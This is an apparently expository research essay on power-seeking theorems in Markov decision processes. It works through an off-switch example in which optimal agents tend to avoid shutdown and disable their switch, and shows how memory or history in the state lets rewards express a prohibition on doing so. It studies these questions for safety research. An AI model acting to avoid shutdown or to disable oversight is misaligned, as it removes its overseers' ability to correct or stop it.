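# How adding history or memory to the state changes formal results about power-seeking

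## Power-seeking theorems and the prohibitions they cannot express

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what an agent will tend to do when nobody knows its goal. They grew out of the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom put forward informally around 2010. It holds that staying in operation and holding resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals should all pursue them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019; conference version 2021) turned the hypothesis into theorems. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and that an agent maximising its long-run average reward will usually avoid being shut down. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) uses this to answer the proposal to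 simply switch off an AI that misbehaves, arguing that if most objectives score higher when the agent stays on, a capable agent will have prepared for an attempt to switch it off.

The rewards in these theorems depend only on the agent's current state, so they cannot express a natural remedy for power-seeking, which is to forbid the agent from disabling its off switch. That rule is about what the agent does, and two agents can be in the same state, with the switch disabled, when only one of them disabled it. To tell them apart, the state has to include some record of the past, and the theorems then apply to a different environment.

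### Markov decision processes

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP has a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a transition function $T$, where $T(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state, and a policy $\pi$ picks an action for each state.

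Future rewards usually count for less than present ones. With a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues split that sum into a part that depends on the policy and a part that depends on the reward. The policy's part is its visit distribution, a list of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state:

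$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s}$ is the vector with a 1 in the entry for state $s$ and 0 everywhere else. The value of the policy is $\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)^{\top}\mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector of rewards. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore have the same value under every reward function on states.

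An agent that does not discount can maximise its average reward per step instead. Rewards from the first few steps then have no effect on the average, which depends only on the states where the agent spends the long run. A terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave, and the standard example is shutdown. An agent that enters a terminal state collects the same reward at every step from then on.

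### The off-switch example

A small environment is enough to show everything the theorems do. An agent starts in state $s_0$, where the off switch works and four actions are available.

| Action at the start | Next state | Terminal states within reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| stop | shutdown, written $\varnothing$ | shutdown only |
| comply | room A | $a_1, a_2$ |
| disable | room B | $b_1, b_2, b_3, b_4$ |
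| delegate | room B | $b_1, b_2, b_3, b_4$ |

Under "comply", the agent leaves the switch alone and works in the smaller room. Under "disable", it disables the switch itself, and under "delegate", it gets someone else to do so. Disabling and delegating both lead to the same room, B. On the next step, the agent picks one of its room's terminal states and stays there. The same four actions are available in every state, so some are redundant. In room A, two actions lead to $a_1$ and two to $a_2$. In room B, each action leads to a different terminal state, and in a terminal state all four do nothing. There are ten states in total, seven of them terminal.

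Complying and then settling in $a_1$ gives the visit distribution

$$\mathbf{e}_{s_0}+\gamma\,\mathbf{e}_{A}+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf{e}_{a_1}$$

with one step at the start, one discounted step in the entrance to room A, and the rest of time in $a_1$.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Take a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions (with bounded rewards, so that the averages exist), work out how well the agent could do from state $s$ under each one, and average. Their measure, POWER, makes two corrections to that average:

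$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the quantity finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw from $[0,1]$. From the entrance to room A, the agent can spend all its remaining time in the better of $a_1$ and $a_2$, so $V^*_R(A,\gamma)-R(A)$ equals $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max(R(a_1),R(a_2))$. The factor in the definition of POWER cancels $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$, so room A's POWER is the expected larger of two uniform draws, which is 2/3. The expected largest of $n$ such draws is $n/(n+1)$, so room B, with four draws, has POWER 4/5, and shutdown, with one, has 1/2. In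 this environment, these values hold at every discount rate between 0 and 1, because the agent takes exactly one step to settle in either room.

Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action as the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it when $R$ is drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. If the rewards are independent draws from any single continuous distribution and the agent maximises average reward, an optimal policy ends in whichever of the seven terminal states has the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to be that one, so shutdown is best with probability 1/7, room A with probability 2/7 and room B with probability 4/7. This result also follows from the definitions alone. "Disable" and "delegate" each have optimality probability 4/7, and the probabilities for the four actions add up to more than 1 because whenever one of these two is optimal, the other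 is too.

Room B has no advantage for an impatient agent. As $\gamma$ falls to 0, only the next state counts, so shutdown, the entrance to A and the entrance to B are each best with probability 1/3. B's advantage comes from its extra terminal states, which matter only to an agent that cares about the future.

POWER and optimality probability agree in this example, but they can disagree in others. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to POWER 3/4 and another to POWER 2/3, yet the action with more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3, so seeking the extra POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions.

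### Orbits, copies and "most"

The probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 depend on treating every state alike. Someone who knows that the agent gets a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else would give "stop" a probability of 1. To get a result that does not depend on such beliefs, Turner and colleagues examine what happens when rewards are swapped between states.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of functions produced by permuting which states receive which rewards. If a function rewards only shutdown, its orbit has ten members, each rewarding one of the ten states. Under average reward, the only optimal choice is shutdown for one member, room A for two and room B for four, so avoiding shutdown is strictly better for six members and worse for one. The other three members reward the start state or a room's entrance, where no policy can stay, so all seven terminal states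 tie.

The same construction works for distributions over reward functions, with a single known reward function as the special case of a distribution concentrated on one point. For two quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$ that depend on the distribution, Turner and colleagues write $f_1(\mathcal{D})\geq_{\text{most}}f_2(\mathcal{D})$ when every orbit satisfies

$$\left|\{\mathcal{D}' : f_1(\mathcal{D}')>f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right|\;\geq\;\left|\{\mathcal{D}' : f_1(\mathcal{D}')<f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right|$$

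where $\mathcal{D}'$ runs over the members of the orbit of $\mathcal{D}$. This is a weaker "most" than the everyday one, since a tied vote satisfies it. What makes it strong is that it has to hold in every orbit, including those of carefully designed reward functions. A distribution that treats all states identically is the only member of its own orbit, and for it the inequality simply holds.

The symmetry condition requires one set of options to contain a copy of another, which means that swapping state labels turns the second set into a subset of the first. The relabelling has to be an involution, meaning that it exchanges some pairs of states and leaves the others unchanged. In the off-switch example, exchanging the entrance of A with the entrance of B, $a_1$ with $b_1$, and $a_2$ with $b_2$ turns everything the agent could do after "comply" into something it could do after "disable".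 No relabelling works in the other direction, because the agent can reach four terminal states after "disable" and only two after "comply".

### The theorems and the swap behind them

All three of the following results are published theorems of Turner and colleagues.

**Proposition 6.9** compares two actions at the same state. Write $F_a$ for the visit distributions available from $s$ when the agent takes action $a$ there, and suppose that $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$. If the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then for every $\gamma$ in $[0,1]$ the expected POWER after $a$ is at least the expected POWER after $a'$, in the sense of $\geq_{\text{most}}$. If, in addition or instead, $a$ and $a'$ (or actions with identical effects) are the only ways from $s$ into the states that lie beyond them, then

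$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)\;\geq_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma)\quad\text{for every }\gamma\in[0,1].$$

If $a$ also allows an option outside the copy that is uniquely optimal for some reward function, the reverse inequalities fail for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

The argument is short enough to give for "comply" and "disable". Let $g=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and suppose that under some reward function $R$ complying is strictly better than disabling. Apply the swap, so that room B's entrance gets the reward that room A's entrance had, and so on. The first line below is what disabling is now worth and the last is what complying is now worth, leaving out the common reward at the start and a common factor of $\gamma$:

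$$\begin{aligned}
&R(A)+g\max\{R(a_1),R(a_2),R(b_3),R(b_4)\}\\
&\quad\geq R(A)+g\max\{R(a_1),R(a_2)\}\\
&\quad> R(B)+g\max\{R(b_1),R(b_2),R(b_3),R(b_4)\}\\
&\quad\geq R(B)+g\max\{R(b_1),R(b_2)\}
\end{aligned}$$

The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that complying was better before the swap. So every reward function that favours "comply" has a partner in its orbit that favours "disable". Because the swap undoes itself, no two reward functions share a partner, so at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour "disable" as favour "comply". In some orbits, more favour "disable", because a reward function that gives reward only at $b_3$ favours "disable" both before and after the swap. The condition about other ways in preserves the comparison with third options. The swap does not change shutdown's reward, so if complying was better than stopping before the swap, disabling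 is better than stopping afterwards.

The same proposition does not show that "disable" tends to beat "stop", because the timing differs. An agent that stops is in its final state after one step, while an agent that enters room B passes through the entrance first. No relabelling turns $\mathbf{e}_{s_0}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{e}_{\varnothing}$ into a visit distribution that also includes the entrance. For shutdown, Turner and colleagues switch to average reward, which such delays do not affect. They record only where a policy spends its time in the long run, which they call a recurrent state distribution. From the start of the off-switch example there are seven of these, one for each terminal state.

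**Theorem 6.13** compares two sets of long-run destinations, $X$ and $Y$, both reachable from $s$. If $X$ contains a copy of $Y$, and the states involved in $X$ and $Y$ do not appear in any other destination that could be uniquely optimal, then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(X,\text{average})\;\geq_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(Y,\text{average})$$

where each side is the probability that some average-optimal policy ends up in that set. The reverse fails if $X$ has a potentially unique optimum outside the copy. With $X=\{b_1,b_2,b_3,b_4\}$ and $Y=\{\varnothing\}$, swapping $\varnothing$ with $b_1$ satisfies the conditions, so ending in room B tends to beat shutdown.

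**Corollary 6.14** sets one particular resting place against all the others. If the agent can reach and stay in state $x$, and can also reach and stay in some other state, then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{all destinations except }x,\ \text{average})\;\geq_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(\{x\},\ \text{average})$$

and the reverse fails as soon as there is a third such state. With $x=\varnothing$ this is the shutdown result. An average-optimal agent might pass through an ordinary resting place on its way elsewhere, but nobody passes through a terminal state, so tending not to end up in shutdown means tending not to enter it.

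Restatements can easily omit the restriction to average reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the model for philosophers and derives shutdown avoidance at every discount rate from a simplified Proposition 6.9, mentioning in a note that the original derivation uses Corollary 6.14. The simplified derivation does not work, at least in the off-switch example.

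The theorems also guarantee less than is true here. Any reward function that gives the ten states ten different rewards has an orbit of 3,628,800 members. The highest terminal reward falls on each terminal state equally often, so shutdown is the best place to end up under average reward for exactly 518,400 members, or one in seven. This count follows from the definitions, without assuming that rewards are drawn independently. Corollary 6.14 guarantees only that the members favoring shutdown do not outnumber those favoring the alternatives.

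Researchers dispute what these theorems imply for real systems. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and Turner and colleagues caution that they do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Thorstad objects that permuting a reward function may produce one the agent could not easily have had. Turner has also become a severe critic of the programme. In a May 2023 note on the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he calls it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", largely because of its unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. Follow-up work replaced optimality with retargetability, a condition on how easily a decision procedure's choice can be redirected. The critics are not attacking the mathematics, which is what changes when the state includes memory.

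### Why the prohibition does not fit

Now try to write "do not disable the switch yourself" as a reward function on the ten states. An agent that disables the switch and settles in $b_1$ has the visit distribution

$$\mathbf{e}_{s_0}+\gamma\,\mathbf{e}_{B}+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf{e}_{b_1}$$

and so does an agent that delegates the job and settles in $b_1$. The two policies have equal value under every reward function on states, at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues call such actions equivalent, and for their purposes the two might as well be one action. It follows directly from the definitions that no reward on these states can make "delegate" strictly better than "disable". A designer can lower the rewards throughout room B, and with a large enough cut the agent will stay out. But that is a different rule, namely that the switch must not end up disabled, whoever does it.

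The obvious fix is to let the reward depend on the action as well as the state. If $R(s_0,\text{disable})=-c$, the other actions carry no penalty, and nothing else changes, then "disable" is worth exactly $c$ less than "delegate" at any discount rate below 1, so an optimal agent never disables. If the prohibition is only an immediate penalty for the act, this reward can express it without memory.

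For an agent that maximises average reward, a single fine of $c$ lowers the average over $n$ steps by $c/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, however large $c$ is. The agent is therefore still indifferent between disabling the switch and delegating. Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown results in this average-reward setting. To make the violation matter there, the designer would have to lower the agent's reward in $b_1$ to $b_4$ permanently if it disabled the switch, and leave it unchanged if it delegated. A reward on state and action cannot do this, because $b_1$ is the same state with the same available actions in both cases.

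Even with discounting, the reward cannot express rules about what should happen after a violation. Let $b_1$ be a state in which the agent reports to its operators and $b_2$ one in which it continues working. A designer might want an agent that disabled its own switch to prefer reporting, and an agent whose switch someone else disabled to prefer working. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the discounted reward from room B onwards on the way to $b_1$ and $b_2$. The total is the reward for disabling or delegating plus $G_1$ or $G_2$, which are the same in both cases. The designer therefore needs $G_1>G_2$ after "disable" and $G_2>G_1$ after "delegate", which no choice of rewards can satisfy. This too follows directly from the definitions, and it still holds if the reward also depends on the next state.

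The difficulty extends beyond off switches. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can convey through a reward that may depend on the state, action and next state, but not on the history. They considered tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Their Theorem 4.1 shows that for each kind there are environments and tasks that no such reward captures. One example is a grid in which the agent may go in any direction as long as it always keeps to the same one. Whether a step is acceptable depends on the agent's earlier steps, which its position on the grid does not reveal. In another example, with two states and two actions, the agent must take a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal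 also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. This is decent evidence that the theorem does not depend on contrived cases, although random sets of policies are a poor stand-in for the rules people want to impose. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond individual counterexamples and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for three classes of task.

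Other formal treatments of power-seeking already separate the two routes into room B. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses finite decision trees and lets the agent have any utility function over final outcomes. In the off-switch example, the tree has one branch for "disable" and another for "delegate", each with its own four endings, so a utility function can rate the endings of one branch differently from those of the other. An MDP can make the same distinction if room B is split into a version the agent reaches by disabling the switch and a version it reaches by delegating. A full record of the past would split it this way. So would a memory automaton, a finite machine that keeps only the facts it was built to track, and for this prohibition it needs to track only a single bit.

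## Adding memory to the state, and why memory alone changes nothing

A single bit is the smallest useful addition to the state. The largest is a complete record of what has happened. In a fully observable environment, where the agent sees the state itself, that record after $t$ steps is the action-observation history

$$h_t=(s_0,x_0,s_1,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},s_t)$$

where $x_i$ is the action at step $i$. Leaving out the actions gives the observation history, $(s_0,s_1,\dots,s_t)$. With a memory automaton, the augmented state pairs the automaton's state with the base state.

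Researchers in automated planning were enlarging states in this way long before anyone proved theorems about power. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes a care robot that is rewarded for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The current state of the ward may not show when the patient last took one. The paper's solution, which goes back to 1996 work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, is to translate the problem into an ordinary MDP whose states include enough history to determine the reward. One extra bit is enough if the robot is rewarded only the first time it reaches some goal.

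For the off switch, a reward can express the prohibition only if the record of the past includes the agent's actions. An agent that disables the switch and one that delegates the job can both pass through $s_0$, $B$ and $b_1$. Their observation histories are then identical, so no reward on observation histories can forbid one route and permit the other. The translation that Thiébaux and colleagues use has the same limitation, because its rewards depend on the sequence of states and its memory updates in the same way for every action that leads from one given state to another.

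### The product with a memory automaton

A memory automaton has a finite set $U$ of memory states, a starting state $u_0$ and an update rule $\delta$. A labelling function $L$ connects it to the environment by assigning a label to each step (a state, action and next state). For the violation flag, $U=\{0,1\}$ and $u_0=0$. The step from $s_0$ to $B$ by "disable" gets the label "violation", and every other step gets an empty label. The update rule changes 0 to 1 on "violation" and otherwise leaves the memory state unchanged, so the flag never turns off once it is on.

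One step in the product MDP goes as follows. The agent is in the augmented state $(s,u)$ and takes action $a$. The environment draws the next base state $s'$ from $T(s,a)$, and $u$ has no influence on that draw. The labelling function then assigns a label to the step, the automaton moves from $u$ to $\delta(u,L(s,a,s'))$, and the agent's new augmented state is the pair of the two results. Writing $T(s,a)(s')$ for the probability of $s'$, the rule is

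$$T'\big((s,u),a\big)(s',u')=\begin{cases}T(s,a)(s') & \text{if } u'=\delta(u,L(s,a,s'))\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Hyde and Santos (2024) define the product with the same rule in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*. In the off-switch example, "disable" takes the agent from $(s_0,0)$ to $(B,1)$, and if it then settles in $b_1$, it stays in $(b_1,1)$. "Delegate" takes it to $(B,0)$ and from there to $(b_1,0)$. A reward on augmented states can give $(b_1,1)$ and $(b_1,0)$ different values.

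A reward machine is a memory automaton that also outputs rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, developed the idea to let a learning agent use the structure of its reward function, which it normally has to treat as a black box. In one of their first examples, an agent moves around a small office floor and earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and delivering it to an office, but only if it obeys a prohibition on breaking decorations. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet" and moves to a second state when the agent picks up coffee. If the agent steps on a decoration, the machine moves to a terminal state that gives no reward. The agent's position does not show whether it is carrying coffee, so a reward based on position alone could not express this task. The reward depends on the past when defined over the base states, but in the product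 it depends only on the present augmented state and the next step. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected return in both formulations.

A finite automaton can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history, and each kind must be describable by a regular expression. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting visits to a state as an example of something no reward machine can do. The obstacle is that the count has no upper limit. A rule that lets the agent disable the switch at most three times needs only five memory states, for zero, one, two, three and more than three times. But no finite automaton can check whether the agent has repaired the switch as often as it has broken it, because the number of outstanding repairs can grow indefinitely.

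Later work lifts the restriction but can make the state space much larger. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the machine, which is enough for any dependence on history that a formal language can express. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a single stack, a pile of symbols of which the machine reads only the top one. In its example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and leave by retracing its own path. A stack has no maximum height, so the product can have infinitely many states. Even if episodes are limited to 20 steps, with four directions and one symbol added per step, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. In the maze, a policy that sees only the top symbol does as well as one that sees the whole stack, because the next step back depends only on that symbol.

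Turner and colleagues assume a finite set of states, so their theorems don't cover a rule that needs an unbounded counter or stack unless the designer also caps episode length. The off-switch prohibition needs only a small, fixed amount of memory, so this limit doesn't affect it.

### What happens to paths, cycles and outcomes

In the base environment, the paths through "disable" and "delegate" merge in room B. Action-observation histories never merge, because each one contains the whole path that led to it. They form a tree with no cycles or terminal states, because every step leads to a longer history. An agent in shutdown stays there, but its history still grows by one ineffective action per step. With four actions and no randomness, there are $4^t$ histories after $t$ steps. Applying theorems about finite MDPs to histories therefore requires a fixed horizon. Two steps are enough in the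 off-switch example, because by then the agent has reached a state it never leaves.

Observation histories also form a tree, but with fewer branches, because actions with the same effect produce the same observation history. In the off-switch example, there are seven observation histories after two steps, one for each terminal state.

The product with a memory automaton stays finite, with $|\mathcal{S}|\times|U|$ states, or 20 for the violation flag. The agent can reach only 15 of them, because the flag can be on only in the entrance to room B and in that room's four terminal states. Paths that merge in the base environment stay separate in the product as long as the automaton's state differs. The product can still contain cycles, but a flag that never turns off breaks every cycle that includes a violation. If the agent could repair the switch and return to the start, the base environment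 would contain a loop from $s_0$ through $B$ and back. In the product, an agent that disabled the switch on this loop would come back to $(s_0,1)$ and could never return to $(s_0,0)$.

An automaton can eliminate terminal states. For example, one that tracks only whether the number of steps so far is odd or even splits shutdown into two augmented states, and the agent alternates between them forever. Neither is terminal in Turner and colleagues' sense, because no action leads from either state directly back to itself. A violation flag does not have this effect, so $(\varnothing,0)$ is terminal, just as $\varnothing$ was.

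The table counts the outcomes that each choice at the start leaves open.

| Action at the start | Terminal states in the base model | Reachable terminal states with a violation flag | Two-step action histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| comply | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| disable | 4, shared with "delegate" | 4, flag on | 4 |
| delegate | 4, shared with "disable" | 4, flag off | 4 |
| **Different outcomes** | **7** | **11** | **16** |

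The flag separates the two ways of ending up in each of $b_1$ to $b_4$, which adds four outcomes to the base model's seven. Action histories separate many more outcomes. An agent that stops and then tries "comply" has a different history from one that stops and then tries "delegate", although both are switched off and the second action does nothing. If each history counts as a separate outcome, stopping leaves as many outcomes open as disabling the switch does. This starts to matter once rewards can differ between those histories.

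### How much memory a prohibition needs

A designer who wants the smallest sufficient memory has to decide which histories to treat as the same. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, answers this question for a decision maker whose tastes and attitudes to risk may depend on the past, over a finite number of periods. Haskell merges two histories when they meet three conditions:

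- they end in the same physical state;
- the decision maker values every possible continuation equally after either of them;
- they still qualify for merging after any further step that is the same in both.

The last condition is needed because without it two histories could share a state now but need different states one step later. Haskell proves in a published proposition that this gives the coarsest memory that works, meaning that any other memory that supports step-by-step evaluation of the same preferences makes at least these distinctions.

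Haskell's decision maker chooses how much to consume, and consumption does not affect the physical state, so the proposition does not strictly cover the off-switch example. The merging rule still makes sense there. Suppose each terminal state has its own reward and values count only future rewards. If the rewards ignore how the agent got there, the rule merges the 16 action histories into the 7 terminal states. If the agent's reward in $b_1$ to $b_4$ is permanently lower after it has disabled the switch itself, the rule merges the histories into 11 outcomes, the same 11 that adding a violation flag produces. One bit of memory is therefore necessary and sufficient for this prohibition. Only a reward that values every action sequence differently needs all 16 histories.

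A one-off penalty needs no memory, because a reward that depends on the state and action can already express it. A prohibition enforced through rewards needs memory only if a violation changes the value of something that comes later.

Prohibitions can also remove actions, and this can require memory even when preferences do not. Haskell points out that two histories may be equivalent in preference but leave different choices available, and then the state must record that difference too. If the designer locks an agent into the reporting state $b_1$ after it disables its switch, the state must include the flag even though no reward depends on it.

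The number of memory states grows quickly with the number of rules. Ten independent yes-or-no flags give 1,024 memory states, and a deadline such as "repair the switch within five steps" needs a countdown. Hyde and Santos propose finding the smallest reward machine from data. They search recorded behaviour for conflicts, where the same state, action and next state came with different rewards. Their program starts with two memory states and adds another each time it cannot explain all the conflicts. With a permanent penalty in the off-switch example, it would find an agent resting in $b_1$ sometimes with the full reward and sometimes with the reduced one, and two memory states would resolve the conflict. But the method depends on violations appearing in the data. If no agent in the records ever disabled its own switch, there would be no conflict to find, and the program would not add the flag.

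### The neutrality result

Adding memory changes the number of states, the paths between them and sometimes the cycles, so one might expect it to change what the power-seeking theorems imply. By itself it does not. Take any reward function $R$ on the base states and copy it onto the product, so that $\tilde R(s,u)=R(s)$ for every memory state $u$. This is a reward that ignores the memory. Then at every discount rate below 1,

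$$\tilde V^*_{\tilde R}\big((s,u),\gamma\big)=V^*_R(s,\gamma)$$

and the optimal actions in $(s,u)$ are the same as the optimal actions in $s$. This follows from the definitions together with one published theorem about policies.

Take any policy on the product and let $\tilde f(s,u)$ be the discounted time that it spends in $(s,u)$. Its value is

$$\sum_{s,u}\tilde f(s,u)\,R(s)=\sum_{s}\Big(\sum_{u}\tilde f(s,u)\Big)R(s)$$

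so the reward depends only on the visits summed over memory states. For each $s$, that sum is the discounted time the agent spends in $s$, whatever the memory. The product rule gives every next base state the same probability as the base environment does. An agent in the base environment could therefore produce the same sums by keeping track of the automaton itself and choosing its actions accordingly. Its policy would depend on the history.

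It remains to show that such a policy cannot do better than one that looks only at the current state. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for every history-dependent policy there is a policy that depends only on the current state and makes the same discounted visits to every state and action. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the original policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the sum over actions, the replacement takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

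$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu(s)}$$

In a finite environment, the reason takes a few lines. The visits of any policy that starts in $s_0$ satisfy the balance equation

$$\mu(s')=\mathbb{1}[s'=s_0]+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,T(s,a)(s')$$

because the environment's response depends only on the current state and action. Replace $\mu(s,a)$ by $\mu(s)\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$ and this becomes the equation for the visits of $\bar\pi$. When $\gamma$ is below 1 it has only one solution, so the two policies make the same visits. The same argument works from any other starting state.

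Laroche and colleagues extend the result to infinite state spaces and undiscounted problems, under a condition on the visits. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states the discounted result for very general state spaces and credits a 1988 proof to Borkar. Laroche and colleagues knew the finite discounted case only from unpublished lecture notes and believed nobody had formally proved it.

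The replacement policy may pick actions at random, but a random choice between actions is never worth more than the best of them. No policy on the product can therefore beat $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$. Some policy attains it, because an agent in the product can follow the best base policy and pay no attention to the memory. As for the optimal actions, taking $a$ in $(s,u)$ and acting optimally afterwards is worth

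$$R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a)(s')\,V^*_R(s',\gamma)$$

and $u$ does not appear in this expression.

Summing over the flag loses information when the policy uses the flag. Suppose the agent tosses a coin between "disable" and "delegate", then settles in $b_1$ if it disabled the switch and in $b_2$ if it delegated. The replacement policy tosses one coin at the start and another in room B. Both policies spend $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}$ of discounted time in each of $b_1$ and $b_2$, so they have the same value under every reward on base states. But the original policy never disables the switch and then settles in $b_2$, while the replacement does so a quarter of the time. Laroche and colleagues warn that equal visits do not imply equal trajectories. A rule about what should follow a violation concerns the link between what the agent did at the start and where it ended up, which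 rewards that ignore the memory cannot capture.

### POWER and optimality probability

POWER depends only on optimal values and optimality probability only on which policies are optimal, so the neutrality result covers both. If someone draws $R$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and copies each draw onto the product, giving a distribution $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$, then

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}}\big((s,u),\gamma\big)=\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma),\qquad \mathbb{P}_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}}\big((s,u),a,\gamma\big)=\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$$

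With independent uniform rewards on the base states, the entrance to room B has POWER 4/5 whether the flag is on or off.

The average-reward results still hold, because the best average reward is the limit of $(1-\gamma)V^*$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The flag turns 7 long-run destinations into 11, but $(b_1,0)$ and $(b_1,1)$ always have the same reward and count as one destination after summing. Shutdown, room A and room B are still best with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and "disable" and "delegate" still tie. The comparisons over "most" reward functions also hold, provided that the orbit contains only the copies of permuted base rewards.

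Even a complete history leaves optimal values and POWER unchanged if the reward ignores it, because the formula for the value of an action then contains no memory state, however many there are. Varricchione and colleagues note that value iteration, the standard way of computing optimal values, still converges for an infinite product when rewards are bounded and discounted.

The result also works in reverse. If the best behaviour has to depend on the past, so must something about the objective. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with a single state and two actions, work and play. The agent adds two objectives, one that discounts steeply and rewards play, and one that discounts slowly and rewards work. Always playing is worth 1.00 and always working 3.00, but playing once and then working forever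 is worth 3.20. No policy that depends only on the state can follow this plan, because the state never changes. Pitis concludes that the combined objective needs either a reward that depends on the past or a larger state in which the best policy is stationary again.

### Where a change can come from

Adding memory to a fully observable environment can therefore change the theorems only if the rewards depend on the memory or the memory limits what the agent can do. Full observability is required because an agent that could not see the base state could use its past to infer where it was, so a larger memory could raise its optimal value even if the rewards did not depend on the memory.

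Forming orbits in the product introduces rewards that depend on the memory. For example, the base reward that gives 1 in $b_1$ and 0 elsewhere has a copy on the 20-state product that gives 1 in both $(b_1,0)$ and $(b_1,1)$. Permuting the 20 augmented states freely turns this copy into an orbit of 190 reward functions, only ten of which ignore the memory. One of the other 180 gives 1 in $(b_1,0)$ and $(\varnothing,0)$. For an agent that maximises average reward under this function, delegating and shutting down are both optimal, but disabling the switch itself is suboptimal. No reward on base states can produce this preference. Counting over the larger orbit therefore answers a different question from counting over the original one, and may give a different result.

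Limits on the agent's options, by contrast, can change the results even when rewards do not depend on the memory. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) discusses environments in which a regular property of the past governs transitions as well as rewards. It notes that these environments are no more expressive than finite MDPs. Power-seeking theorems for finite MDPs can therefore still apply, but to an environment with different options. In the off-switch example, suppose every action in $(B,1)$ now leads to the reporting state $b_1$, and keep the independent uniform rewards that do not depend on the memory. The POWER of $(B,1)$ falls from 4/5 to 1/2, the same as shutdown. Under average reward, the optimality probability of "disable" falls from 4/7 to 1/7, while that of "delegate" stays at 4/7.

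## Rewards over complete histories

An objective can depend on the past most freely when it gives every complete action-observation history its own value. Such a utility function $u$ covers histories of a fixed length and need not be a sum of rewards collected along the way. In a deterministic environment, the agent picks the available history with the highest utility. A designer can forbid the agent from disabling the switch by giving low utility to every history in which it does so, and can write other rules about the agent's conduct in the same way. Turner found that the tendency to seek power disappears when utility functions are this general.

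### Why every branch ties

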